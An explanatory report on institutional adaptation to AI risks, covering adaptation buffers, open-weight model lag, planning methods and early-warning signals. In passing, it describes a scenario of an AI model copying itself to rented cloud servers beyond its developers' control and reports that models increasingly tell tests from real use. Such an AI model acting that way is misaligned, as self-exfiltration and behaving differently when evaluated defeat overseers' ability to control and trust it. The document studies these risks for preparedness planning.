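# How institutions can adapt to rapid AI-enabled change: contingency planning, early warning and recovery

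## What does it mean for an institution to adapt, and why is speed the difficulty?

Governments, companies and public services adapt to artificial intelligence (AI) by making changes in society that reduce the harm an AI capability does, without changing the AI itself or how widely it has spread. A bank adapts to voice cloning when it stops accepting a familiar voice as proof of identity. An election authority adapts to forged videos when it decides in advance how it will respond to one. Adaptation is part of resilience, which is the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks.

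Societies have adapted to other technologies, usually slowly. Road deaths rose with the number of motor vehicles for much of the twentieth century, then began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. The short essay *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* attributes the fall to seatbelts, airbags, crumple zones, speed limits, awareness campaigns and a change in attitudes to drink-driving. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) notes that decades passed between a wide understanding of the harm from smoking and the measures against it. Institutions may not have decades to adapt to AI. A capability that only a few laboratories have can be within reach of anyone with a good computer a year later, so an institution that adapts well but slowly may finish after the harm has happened.

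### How a capability appears and how it spreads

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer adjusts by training the model on data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science for governments, uses "general-purpose AI" to mean models and systems that can do a wide variety of tasks, such as writing, programming and making images. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, so that it can run commands, browse websites or send messages over many steps with little supervision. Attackers and defenders can both use agents to carry out steps that they would have to take themselves if they were using a chatbot.

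How a developer releases a model determines how much control anyone keeps over it. With a closed model, the developer keeps the parameters private and gives customers access through its own interface, where it can monitor use, block requests, ban users or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, the developer permanently loses these controls, because anyone can download the parameters, modify them and run them on private machines. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, describes the benefits of openness: users can keep their data in-house, adapt the model to their own task and rely on it to stay the same unless they change it.

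The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights in June 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the model refused most openly malicious cyber requests. However, it refused none of ten tasks that required it to build working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. Anyone who hosts the model can in any case circumvent its refusals.

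An AI capability can exist without people using it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates the invention of a method from the products built on it, their early adoption and people's later adaptation to them, and he sees a big gap between models and useful products. Use also varies widely between countries. At the start of 2026, Bengio and colleagues put weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more, while adoption across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America probably remained below 10%. Slow adoption is some comfort, but less for misuse than for ordinary business, because a criminal can skip most of the buying, testing, approval and staff training that a hospital needs for a new tool.

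The cost of building an AI model with a given capability falls over time. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that, and Bernardi and colleagues cite a later count of 56 models, from 29 organisations, that used more computing power than GPT-3. Training the most advanced models, by contrast, costs more every year, so a government that wants to watch their developers has a small and visible group to deal with. If it worries instead about a fixed ability, such as helping a novice break into a power grid, the group it must watch keeps growing.

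### Where an institution can intervene

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path from an AI system to the damage it causes into five stages: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Their running example is spear phishing, which means sending fraudulent messages tailored to a particular recipient. A developer trains a general-purpose model that can write such messages (development), and the model becomes available to many people, including criminals (diffusion). A criminal uses it to automate messages to the staff of an arms manufacturer (use). One of the staff is deceived, and the criminal gains access to sensitive files (initial harm). The criminal then sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses, and people die as a result (impact).

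Measures at the first two stages change the capability or its availability. For instance, a developer can train the model to refuse suspicious requests or release it gradually. Bernardi and colleagues want to keep such measures but think they will become less effective over time, since ever smaller groups can train capable models and users find ways around safeguards. The measures also restrict legitimate uses, since a filter that withholds virology information from terrorists also withholds it from students.

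Adaptation begins at the third stage, and it takes three forms.

- **Avoid.** The manufacturer makes the attack harder to attempt by keeping the names and contact details of its staff off the public internet. The state makes it costlier by prosecuting offenders. Punishment comes after the crime, but it belongs here because it works, where it works at all, by deterring the next attempt.
- **Defend.** Given that the messages arrive, the firm lowers the chance that they succeed. It trains staff, installs software that flags suspect mail, and lets only a handful of people open the most sensitive files, each with a colleague's approval.
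- **Remedy.** Given that the criminal gets in, the firm and the government reduce what follows. The firm can keep some false documents on its servers, so that the buyer cannot trust what it has bought. The government can make it less attractive for engineers to work for the foreign state, because a stolen blueprint is often of little use without somebody who knows the unwritten part.

Few of these measures involve AI, and most would also help against a human fraudster. Their effects multiply, because expected damage is roughly the number of attempts, times the share that succeed, times the average damage per success. As an illustration, a firm that halves each factor cuts expected damage to an eighth, assuming attackers do not respond by trying harder. An institution that cannot reduce the number of attempts may still be able to reduce the other two factors.

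Elections are a harder case. The use is making synthetic media, perhaps aimed at individual voters, and the initial harm is that voters believe something false about a candidate or about where to vote. The impact is a distorted result and a loss of trust, which includes what researchers call the liar's dividend, where a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake. Governments can criminalise interference, and platforms can require some proof that an account belongs to a human being. Bernardi and colleagues list awareness campaigns, records of where media came from, and tools that detect AI-generated content as defences. The remedy is an open investigation or, in the extreme, a rerun of the vote, which Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have all held for various reasons. Most of the work has to come early, because a rerun is a drastic remedy and polling day will not be postponed if the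 defences are late.

The framework helps people think of measures, but Bernardi and colleagues do not claim that any particular measure is worth its cost or estimate how long any of them takes. They also describe a cycle that a society has to keep repeating. People identify, forecast and assess the risks, then find and compare possible responses, and then put the chosen ones in place and measure whether they work. They define resilience as the capacity to carry out this cycle, which is narrower than the usual definition.

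For the arms manufacturer, the first step is finding out that models can now write convincing personal messages. It could learn this from reports of large training runs before the model exists, tests before release, data on how people use the model, or the first successful frauds. The earlier sources leave more time to respond but are less certain. Two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, acted on early information when they funded work to harden infrastructure against cyberattack, in anticipation of AI that finds software flaws. In the second step, the firm compares staff training with filters and tighter access, taking into account how much they would disrupt legitimate correspondence. In the third, it introduces the measures it has chosen, perhaps sends its staff test messages, and repeats the process for whatever risk remains.

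Bernardi and colleagues expect the third step to be difficult even for the well informed. The people who must act may not understand the risk as well as those who studied it. Organisations may lack money or skilled staff, or may need others to act with them, sometimes in other countries. Delay can also make some harms harder to fix. Their example is a labour market disrupted so badly that the resulting instability is harder to deal with than the first job losses would have been.

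### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (April 2025), uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time an institution has to complete the cycle. The buffer starts when people can clearly forecast a capability, which may be before any frontier model has it, and ends when the capability is widely available. During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. By this definition, she judged that the buffer had already started for models able to help novices make known pathogens.

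She sees two ways to lengthen a buffer. Developers can delay open release, and researchers can get better at forecasting specific dangerous capabilities so that preparation starts sooner. She offers this as an alternative to keeping dangerous models out of circulation indefinitely. The choice between the two approaches depends on which harms a society can tolerate even once. Even under her own proposal, she does not much like the world's chances if several new threats come within a few years, together with economic and geopolitical turmoil.

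The buffer is usually measured by how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. On its index, which combines many tests, the gap was about as large as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

AISI estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models in cyberattack skills, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, suited to anyone from a technically minded novice to an expert with ten years' experience, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model four months older. In a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack requires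 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. AISI gives the second comparison less weight because it rests on fewer tests.

Other measurements differ somewhat. CAISI also matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, a lag of about four months, but matched its overall ability with that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old. Epoch AI's figures instead show a longer lag in cyber than in general ability. *Open-weight models*, its running list of findings, puts the cyber lag at six to seven months in October 2026, for the newer GLM-5.3. Different tests and models probably explain much of this disagreement. It would be rash to read a trend into these figures, since they move by two months with the choice of test.

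The real gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared results on public tests with results on private ones, which developers cannot train towards. It concluded that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though poor hosting of the open models may have exaggerated the difference. CAISI's results also suggest a wider gap. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished software test of its own.

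Other factors shorten the time. Attackers need not wait for an open-weight model if they can steal a closed model's parameters or bypass its safeguards with prompts. Toner says a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. AISI thinks its set-up slightly underestimated the open models. It also warns that the measured lag does not predict how soon they will match the unusually large jump in cyber ability that came with two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026. Testers may also miss a capability when it first appears. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable.

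Cost is not much of a barrier once a model's parameters are published. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 at the developers' advertised prices, though the real cost of running an open-weight model may vary with the provider. Hardware does not remain a barrier for long either. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less.

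### A time budget

A simple sum brings the cycle and the buffer together. An institution is in time if

detection + decision + implementation ≤ buffer,

where detection is the time until somebody with responsibility knows about the capability, decision the time until somebody with authority orders a response, and implementation the time until the response works in practice. The numbers below are an illustration and come from no measurement. They assume a buffer of 120 days, which is close to Epoch AI's four months.

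| Institution | Detection | Decision | Implementation | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprepared | 20 | 40 | 150 | 210 days | 90 days late |
| Authority agreed in advance | 20 | 5 | 150 | 175 days | 55 days late |
| Resources in stock | 20 | 40 | 80 | 140 days | 20 days late |
| Both | 20 | 5 | 80 | 105 days | 15 days to spare |

Better warning alone would not let the unprepared institution respond in time. Even if it learned of the capability on the first day and decided within an hour, implementation would take 150 days, which is longer than the buffer. Agreed authority or stocked resources alone would also leave it late, but the two together would let it respond in time.

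The result is sensitive to the length of the buffer. With seven months, the upper end of AISI's range, the unprepared institution would finish around the last day. With three months, Epoch AI's estimate in October 2025, even the prepared institution would finish about two weeks late.

The sum treats the stages as strictly consecutive, so it overstates the delay where an institution can begin useful, low-effort work before anyone makes a formal decision. It also leaves out the backlog that can build up when threats keep arriving, even if the institution has a tolerable plan for any single one. Suppose a new capability of similar weight appears every 120 days and the same team has to deal with each in turn. After a year, four have appeared. The unprepared team has dealt with one and is still busy with the second, while the prepared team has finished three and just started on the fourth.

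Most practices for coping with sudden change shorten one term of the sum. Detection takes less time when institutions choose signposts (measurements that show whether a plan's assumptions still hold) and when organisations report incidents and near misses quickly. A finding held for an annual report waits six months on average, longer than a four-month buffer. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, published in Transformer, explains that the International AI Safety Report began to publish interim updates because of this problem.

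At the decision stage, governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. If they act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they leave people exposed. Triggers and if-then commitments ease the dilemma because officials, who still have to argue about what to do, can do so before they need to act. A trigger is a value or event at which an agreed action begins, and an if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated measure if a stated capability or event appears.

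Implementation, the largest term in the example, takes less time when an institution has already written a contingency plan, signed the contracts and arranged surge capacity (extra trained people and resources for a crisis). A government also saves time by building a payment system for displaced workers before it needs one. Exercises shorten both decision and implementation, because people who have rehearsed a response spend less time working out who may order it and how to carry it out.

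Some practices reduce the harm from a late response without making the response faster. Containment stops an incident from spreading, backup systems and manual procedures keep an essential service running, and recovery plans restore it if it fails. These practices matter because no institution will respond to every threat before the buffer runs out. Where even one late response would be intolerable, the remaining options are to lengthen the buffer or stop the capability from spreading at all, which are forms of prevention rather than adaptation.

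We mostly don't know how long real institutions take over each term. Bengio and colleagues judge that efforts to build societal resilience to AI are uneven and largely untested, though incident response is relatively mature. A ministry that allows 80 days for implementation in its plan is therefore guessing, and it has little way of knowing whether the true figure is 60 or 200 until it has run the plan, either in an exercise or for real.

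## How can an institution plan for events it cannot forecast?

Most governments plan for emergencies by listing what could go wrong, estimating how likely each event is and how much harm it would do, and preparing first for whatever scores highest on both. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) calls this approach "predict-then-act" and contrasts it with "monitor-and-adapt", where planners look for measures that hold up across many possible futures and then watch for signs that the plan needs to change.

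Ranking risks by likelihood and impact works reasonably well for events with a long record. British officials put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3% a year because the twentieth century had three pandemics. AI has no comparable record, and Mengesha and colleagues note that experts' estimates of when advanced AI will arrive differ by orders of magnitude. This is deep uncertainty, meaning experts cannot agree on probabilities or on how causes lead to outcomes. A planner can still multiply likelihood by impact, but the result will depend mostly on whose guesses the planner uses.

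### How the UK ranked the right risk and prepared for the wrong disease

From 2005 until just before COVID-19, the UK's risk assessments described pandemic influenza as the most significant civil emergency facing the country. Yet the government virtually abandoned its only pandemic strategy, written in 2011, as soon as the COVID-19 pandemic began. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic, traces much of the failure to the scenarios behind those assessments.

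For each risk, officials wrote a "reasonable worst case", a challenging but plausible version of the event. In the 2019 assessment, the influenza scenario involved 820,000 deaths and harm to half the population. The other infectious disease scenario involved only 200 deaths and 2,000 other casualties, because the health department based it entirely on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03. No scenario covered a pandemic of any disease other than influenza. The department's expert committee had advised in 2013 that a new infectious disease was likely, but that nobody could estimate its likelihood or impact more precisely. Hallett calls the reliance on SARS alone a significant error.

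Officials left a severe non-influenza pandemic off the list because they assumed that influenza could represent all pandemics. That omission was probably a more serious fault than ranking risks by multiplying likelihood by deaths. A non-influenza pandemic as deadly as the influenza scenario, with a chance of only 1 in 1,000 a year, would have had an expected toll of 820 deaths a year. This is four times the expected toll of a SARS-like outbreak happening every year, so the risk would have stood out in the ranking if it had been listed.

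The influenza scenario also left out countermeasures, since their effect would depend on the virus. Planners therefore focused on coping with mass illness and gave too little thought to stopping it. The UK had no system for testing, tracing and isolating people that it could scale up for a pandemic. The government also hadn't fully assessed the risks of its own possible responses. One such response, lockdown, partly accounted for a 25% fall in GDP between February and April 2020. A plan for an AI emergency could repeat this mistake if, for example, it called for shutting down a cloud service and nobody had checked which hospitals depend on it.

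Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat from 2016 to 2020, defended the system before the inquiry. She said that nobody could reasonably plan for everything, and that the secretariat did not have the capacity for multiple pandemic scenarios. The system instead relied on identifying the capabilities the country needed and adapting them quickly when events differed from the plan. Limited capacity is a fair objection, and anyone who proposes more scenarios has to address it. But adding a second pandemic scenario would not have meant planning for everything, and Hallett judged that a coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable after SARS and MERS, both coronavirus diseases. The system's approach also depended on having suitable capabilities to adapt, and the country had none for contact tracing.

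In 2021 the Royal Academy of Engineering, in the first external review of the UK's method, recommended a range of scenarios for each risk. It also advised against letting likelihood drive priorities, because officials cannot estimate it with much confidence across all risks. Hallett agreed with both points.

### What the UK's risk assessment filters out

The UK keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. According to an official guide to the method, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released among its evidence, a risk must have a credible possibility of occurring within two years to be included. This generally means evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year. For deliberate attacks, officials can instead show that somebody has the intent and the capability, and that the country is vulnerable. They may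 leave out a risk if there is too little evidence to assess it, or if its impact resembles that of a more likely risk.

The two-year horizon has since lengthened. Departments now assess likelihood over two to five years, according to the Cabinet Office's July implementation report, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). Even two years is a long time in AI, so the horizon excludes fewer AI events than it might seem to. The horizon matters more for preparations that take longer than two years, such as passing a law that allows officials to order a shutdown.

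Mengesha and colleagues also criticise the likelihood floor, although they point out that some forecasts put severe AI risks well above it. The floor is very low. A bigger obstacle is that somebody must produce evidence that an unprecedented event meets it, and a lack of evidence is itself a reason to exclude the event. The alternative test helps with criminals who use AI, since police and intelligence agencies can judge their intent, but not with an AI agent that causes harm without any attacker behind it.

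The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* explains that the assessment aims to cover a representative range of risks rather than every risk, so that planners can prepare for consequences that many causes share. This is sensible, because a hospital needs backup power whether a storm or an AI-enabled attack cuts off its supply. Such planning covers many of the emergencies AI could cause, but it leaves out responses that no familiar emergency requires, such as finding and stopping copies of a model on rented servers.

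### Choosing a plan without agreeing on the odds

Robust decision making is a method for choosing between plans when the people involved disagree about probabilities. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out its foundations in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), a book from the research organisation RAND. In outline, it has four steps.

1. The people with a stake in the decision agree on their goals, the options, the uncertain factors and a model that connects them. They do not have to agree on how likely anything is.
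2. Analysts run every option through the model under many combinations of the uncertain factors, often thousands.
3. They pick out the futures in which an option fails and work out what those futures have in common.
4. They revise the option so that it fails in fewer futures, show what the improvement costs, and go round again.

Analysts often compare options by regret, which is how much worse an option does in a given future than the best option for that future. Suppose a hospital group relies on an AI scheduling system and must decide how much manual backup to pay for. The figures below are invented costs in millions of pounds.

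| Option | If outages are rare | If outages are common | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backup | 0 | 100 | 60 |
| Full backup | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Small backup that can grow | 10 | 50 | 10 |

In hindsight, another option is always better than the small backup, but never by much. The small backup has the lowest expected cost if the chance of common outages is between about 17% and 75%. Two managers who put that chance at 20% and 70% would therefore both choose it, without having to settle who is right.

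The third step is to look for conditions that would make the chosen plan fail. The small backup might fail if outages became common faster than the hospitals could train more staff, so the group should find out how long training takes.

The method depends on a usable model of how actions lead to results. Water engineers have one for a reservoir, but nobody has a very reliable one for an AI crisis, so planners have to use judgement in place of the simulation.

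### Pathways, signposts and triggers

A robust plan can still become outdated. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, a 2013 paper by Marjolijn Haasnoot, Jan Kwakkel, Warren Walker and Judith ter Maat, describes a plan as a sequence of actions with agreed points for switching between them. The paper's example is water management in the Rhine delta in the Netherlands.

Planners begin by setting objectives and listing possible actions. For each action, they identify the conditions under which it would stop meeting the objectives, called its tipping point. They can often calculate the tipping point without forecasting the year it will arrive, which depends on how fast conditions change. Next they draw a map of pathways, similar to a metro map, showing which actions remain open after each tipping point and which early choices would close off later ones. They choose a pathway to start on, take any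 small steps that keep the alternatives open, and decide which signposts to watch and which trigger values should prompt a switch.

For example, the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which the Environment Agency published in 2012, leaves room to change London's flood defences during the century. It keeps the existing Thames Barrier in use for several decades and leaves open whether to improve it or build a new one later. The agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level, peak river flow and the condition of the defences, and reviews the plan as the evidence changes. In 2023 it brought forward the date for raising the river defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050.

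A trigger has to come well before the tipping point, because the next action takes time. In the simplest case,

trigger = tipping point − (fastest plausible rate of change × lead time).

Suppose a city's barrier is adequate for up to 60 cm of sea-level rise, replacing it takes 25 years, and the sea could rise by 1 cm a year. The city must commit to the replacement by the time the sea has risen 35 cm. If the plausible rate increases to 1.4 cm a year, it must commit at 25 cm.

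AI is harder to plan for than sea-level rise. Sea level changes slowly and gauges measure it well, whereas the measured lag between open-weight and closed models depends on the choice of test. Lead times may also be longer than the adaptation buffer. If so, waiting until a closed model shows the capability would be too late, and an institution would need to either act on an earlier, less certain signpost or have the response ready beforehand.

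### Planning around what a government must be able to do

In capability-based planning, planners imagine many different emergencies, ask what a government would have to be able to do in each, and prepare the response capabilities that many of them require. Defence and homeland security planners have worked this way for decades. Suppose an unreleased AI model copies itself to rented cloud servers. Even without knowing how likely this is, planners can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, and what legal power it would have to make the cloud company switch off the servers.

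The choice of scenarios still shapes the plan. In the 2000s, US officials derived a national list of response capabilities from 15 National Planning Scenarios. Twelve of these involved terrorism, so the list leaned towards terrorism too. But working closely through a few hand-picked scenarios can reveal details that a broad survey could easily miss. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) does this with three scenarios for the US government: loss of control over an AI system, theft of a model's parameters, and use of a public model to develop biological weapons. In the loss-of-control scenario, worried employees of the AI company do not know whom in government to contact, so the paper recommends a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency.

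Mengesha and colleagues, five researchers in a summer programme, tried to cover a wide range of scenarios. For each of four classes of threat (loss of control, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological attacks and AI-enabled cyberattacks), they chose three questions with two possible answers. For cyberattacks, the questions are whether somebody intends the harm, whether access to the AI capability is concentrated or widespread, and whether the AI acts on its own or a human approves the decisive step. This gives eight combinations of answers per class, and the team looked for a scenario to fit each one. Where several fitted, they chose the most severe. They did not consider likelihood when choosing scenarios. Four classes of eight would make 32 scenarios, but the paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

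One paper defines a response capability as a function applied to a target. For example, "contain" applied to "deployment" means cutting off a model that is in use. The paper lists 65 of these pairs. For each pair in each scenario, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions, called gates.

- **Applicable:** does the scenario create a need for this response capability? If not, the rater leaves the rest blank.
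- **Deployable:** could a competent government improvise it in time, without specific preparation?
- **Necessary:** would the response fail without it, because no realistic substitute exists?

The rater also gives two scores from 1 to 3, writing down the reasons before scoring. Effectiveness runs from a negligible difference (1) to one that changes the course of the crisis (3). Externalities are the burdens created by the government's own action, from money and effort (1) to harm that lasts for years or falls on people who were hardly at risk (3). A response capability that gets a "no" on the deployable question stays under consideration, but the government has to prepare it in advance.

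### A small worked example

The ratings below are invented. They cover three scenarios and two response capabilities: a lead body that brings together the agencies and companies involved, and a legal order that makes a provider shut a model down. Severity is 1 for national harm, 2 for global catastrophe and 3 for a threat to human survival.

| Scenario (severity) | Response capability | Applicable | Deployable | Necessary | Effectiveness | Externalities |
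|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model copies itself to rented servers (3) | Lead body | yes | no | yes | 2 | 1 |
| | Shutdown order | yes | no | yes | 3 | 2 |
| Criminals attack hospitals with an open-weight model (1) | Lead body | yes | yes | no | 2 | 1 |
| | Shutdown order | no | – | – | – | – |
| Attacker uses a popular closed model to make a pathogen (2) | Lead body | yes | yes | yes | 2 | 1 |
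| | Shutdown order | yes | no | no | 2 | 3 |

The shutdown order does not apply to the hospital attack because the criminals run the model on their own machines, so there is no provider to receive it. In the pathogen scenario, the order might stop other attackers, but it would also cut off many people who had nothing to do with the threat.

A government then picks a decision rule that fits its priorities and calculates the share of scenarios in which each response capability satisfies that rule. Mengesha and colleagues report results for five rules.

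| Rule | What passes | Lead body | Shutdown order |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret | applicable, effectiveness at least 2, externalities at most 2 | 3/3 | 1/3 |
| Decisive-only | effectiveness 3, externalities at most 2 | 0/3 | 1/3 |
| Do-no-harm | effectiveness at least 2, externalities 1 | 3/3 | 0/3 |
| Load-bearing | necessary, effectiveness at least 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Worst-case | as load-bearing, in scenarios of severity 3 only | 1/3 | 1/3 |

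The lead body ranks first under three rules and ties under the worst-case rule. The shutdown order ranks first only if the government cares solely about measures that change the outcome. The deployable column shows that no government could improvise the order in either scenario that calls for it, so ministers who want that power have to seek it in advance. With so few scenarios, a single rating can change the results a lot. If the rater had given the shutdown order a 2 for externalities in the pathogen case, the order's no-regret share would have doubled.

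### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues had time to rate 13 of the 65 response capabilities. They assigned the ratings themselves and rated each capability at most twice. Mobilising institutions and joint international action ranked highest under nearly every rule. The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which containing deployment ranked highest, passing in 32% of scenarios, and mobilising institutions passed in 4%. The researchers conclude that, if a fuller study finds the same pattern, a government could start on coordination before it has decided how much risk to accept. They suggest naming a lead institution for each type of crisis and checking which contacts with laboratories, vendors and foreign regulators the government could call on.

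This is sensible advice, but the ranking supports it less strongly than it seems to. Coordination helps a little in almost any emergency and rarely hurts anybody, so a rule that counts the scenarios in which a measure helps at least partly is almost bound to favour it. Most of the rules use that same low bar for effectiveness, so their results are not really independent evidence for coordination.

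In some loss-of-control scenarios, however, up to 12 of the 13 response capabilities were indispensable, while biological scenarios had few indispensable ones. The paper concludes that a government with only part of the set may effectively have nothing. If so, a government that buys capabilities in ranked order cannot expect each one to make it somewhat safer in those scenarios, because the benefit comes only when the set is complete. The high count is probably due in part to the definition, because a capability also counts as indispensable if other measures that the response needs depend on it, and that can be true of nearly every step in a long chain of actions.

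The pilot also suggests that improvisation will not be enough. Twelve of the 13 response capabilities would mostly need advance preparation. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control, 57% for concentration of power, 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyber threats. The difference is plausible, since health agencies and cyber-incident teams already exist, but there is no established service for recovering control of an AI system. The team found that the only capabilities unique to threats to human survival were those for containing computing hardware, models, deployment and infrastructure. One scenario, about a race to build the most advanced AI, had no indispensable response capability, which may mean that crisis response is the wrong way to deal with it.

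Mengesha and colleagues describe their ratings as "underpowered and limited". Where no state has ever acted, a rating is an informed guess. A full matrix with several raters would take thousands of judgements. The team tried using language models as raters but wants them checked against experts before relying on them. The choice of classes and axes limits what the method can find, and another team would have chosen differently. Even when scenarios are unweighted, including many cyber scenarios gives more weight to whatever helps against cyberattacks. The output is a rough order of priority, which is not enough for a finance ministry to decide how to divide a budget. The method also assumes a generally competent government without checking what a particular one can do, and it sets no triggers for action.

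Hammond's objection about capacity applies here too. Five people produced a partial matrix over a summer, so the approach looks feasible for a government, but they stopped at 13 for lack of person-hours.

### What the UK government has added

The UK already checks some of what the pilot assumed. Its National Capabilities Assessment tests how ready the government is in 23 areas of response. In 2026, with support from the Government Office for Science, officials set up a dedicated team to challenge the results for the first time. The assessment is internal, and the Cabinet Office mentions "systemic findings" without listing them, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials considered an AI emergency or how ready the country is for one.

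The assessment still measures readiness against reasonable worst cases, so it can find only the gaps that those scenarios expose. The pandemic scenario now covers all five routes of transmission, which corrects the 2019 error for that one risk. Officials are reviewing whether to use several scenarios for each risk, with changes due from 2027. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) still selects the most significant risks by likelihood and impact. Officials treat AI mainly as a chronic risk, one that builds up gradually, though the 2026 register covers emergencies that AI could cause or worsen, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

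The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) provides a range of futures, which the risk assessment lacks. It describes five possible worlds and deliberately gives no likelihoods. The worlds differ along six axes: AI capability, access to models, security, adoption, job losses and international cooperation. The first edition, in 2023, used five axes with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations. Analysts removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition keeps this framework and adds new evidence and a sixth axis. The scenarios leave out any action by the UK government so that departments can add a policy and see how it fares.

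Testing a shutdown order against different scenarios can show when it would be useful. In the Open Frontier scenario, open-weight models are nearly as good as closed ones, so an order to a provider would leave attackers with plenty of alternatives. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and the US controls access to the leading systems, so a British order might not be enforceable against the relevant company. The order looks most useful where leading models are closed and allies cooperate. A department that wants this option would therefore have to work on agreements with other governments as well as on its own legal powers.

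The five worlds are broad and do not specify who must do what when something goes wrong. Mengesha and colleagues found that each of their own scenarios could happen in at least two of the five, although most fit Take-Off better than Slow Burn, the world in which AI progress slows and security measures contain most harms. The UK has a set of AI futures in one office and a test of response capabilities in another, but according to the paper, the government has not named a body to turn the futures into requirements for the test.

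## Which signals give early warning, and how far can they be trusted?

An adaptive plan works only if somebody notices when its assumptions stop holding. A government or company can watch for signals ranging from forecasts, which may come years before any harm, to the harm itself. Earlier signals are usually less certain.

| Signal | When it usually comes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | Months or years before the capability | Experts misjudge the pace |
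| Capability tests | Shortly before or after a model's release | Tests run out of hard tasks, and real work is messier |
| Spread to cheap or open-weight models | Months after the first model | The measured lag depends on the test |
| Threat intelligence | Once attackers have started | Analysts see only the misuse they can monitor |
| Near misses | Before serious harm, with luck | Counts also rise when people report more |
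| Realised harm | Too late for the first victims | Rare events take years to count |

### Forecasts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and experts in several fields, including AI. Both groups estimated how well AI models would do by mid-2025 on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension, and when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In a 2025 review, the institute found that both had underestimated progress. Across the four questions, the experts had given the actual results an average probability of about 25%, and the superforecasters about 10%. The experts had put the chance of a gold medal by 2025 at 8.6%, and the superforecasters at 2.3%, but AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025.

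Four questions is a small sample, and the same advances in AI probably drove all four results, so they may reflect one large error rather than four separate ones. But people close to the field have also been surprised since. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi, reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to make AI research 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year, well below an estimate of about twice as fast for one company in November.

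Planners can't make forecasts reliable warnings of harm just by moving their dates earlier, because even an accurate forecast of AI test scores may predict harm poorly. Forecasts are most useful for starting cheap preparations that take a long time, such as drafting a law or deciding who would be in charge.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, produces the best-known measure of how quickly they are improving. Its time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled contractors attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve of roughly this form:

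probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. If b were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours would have an 80% horizon of 30 minutes.

The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, and an agent usually finishes much faster. The agent doesn't have an even chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

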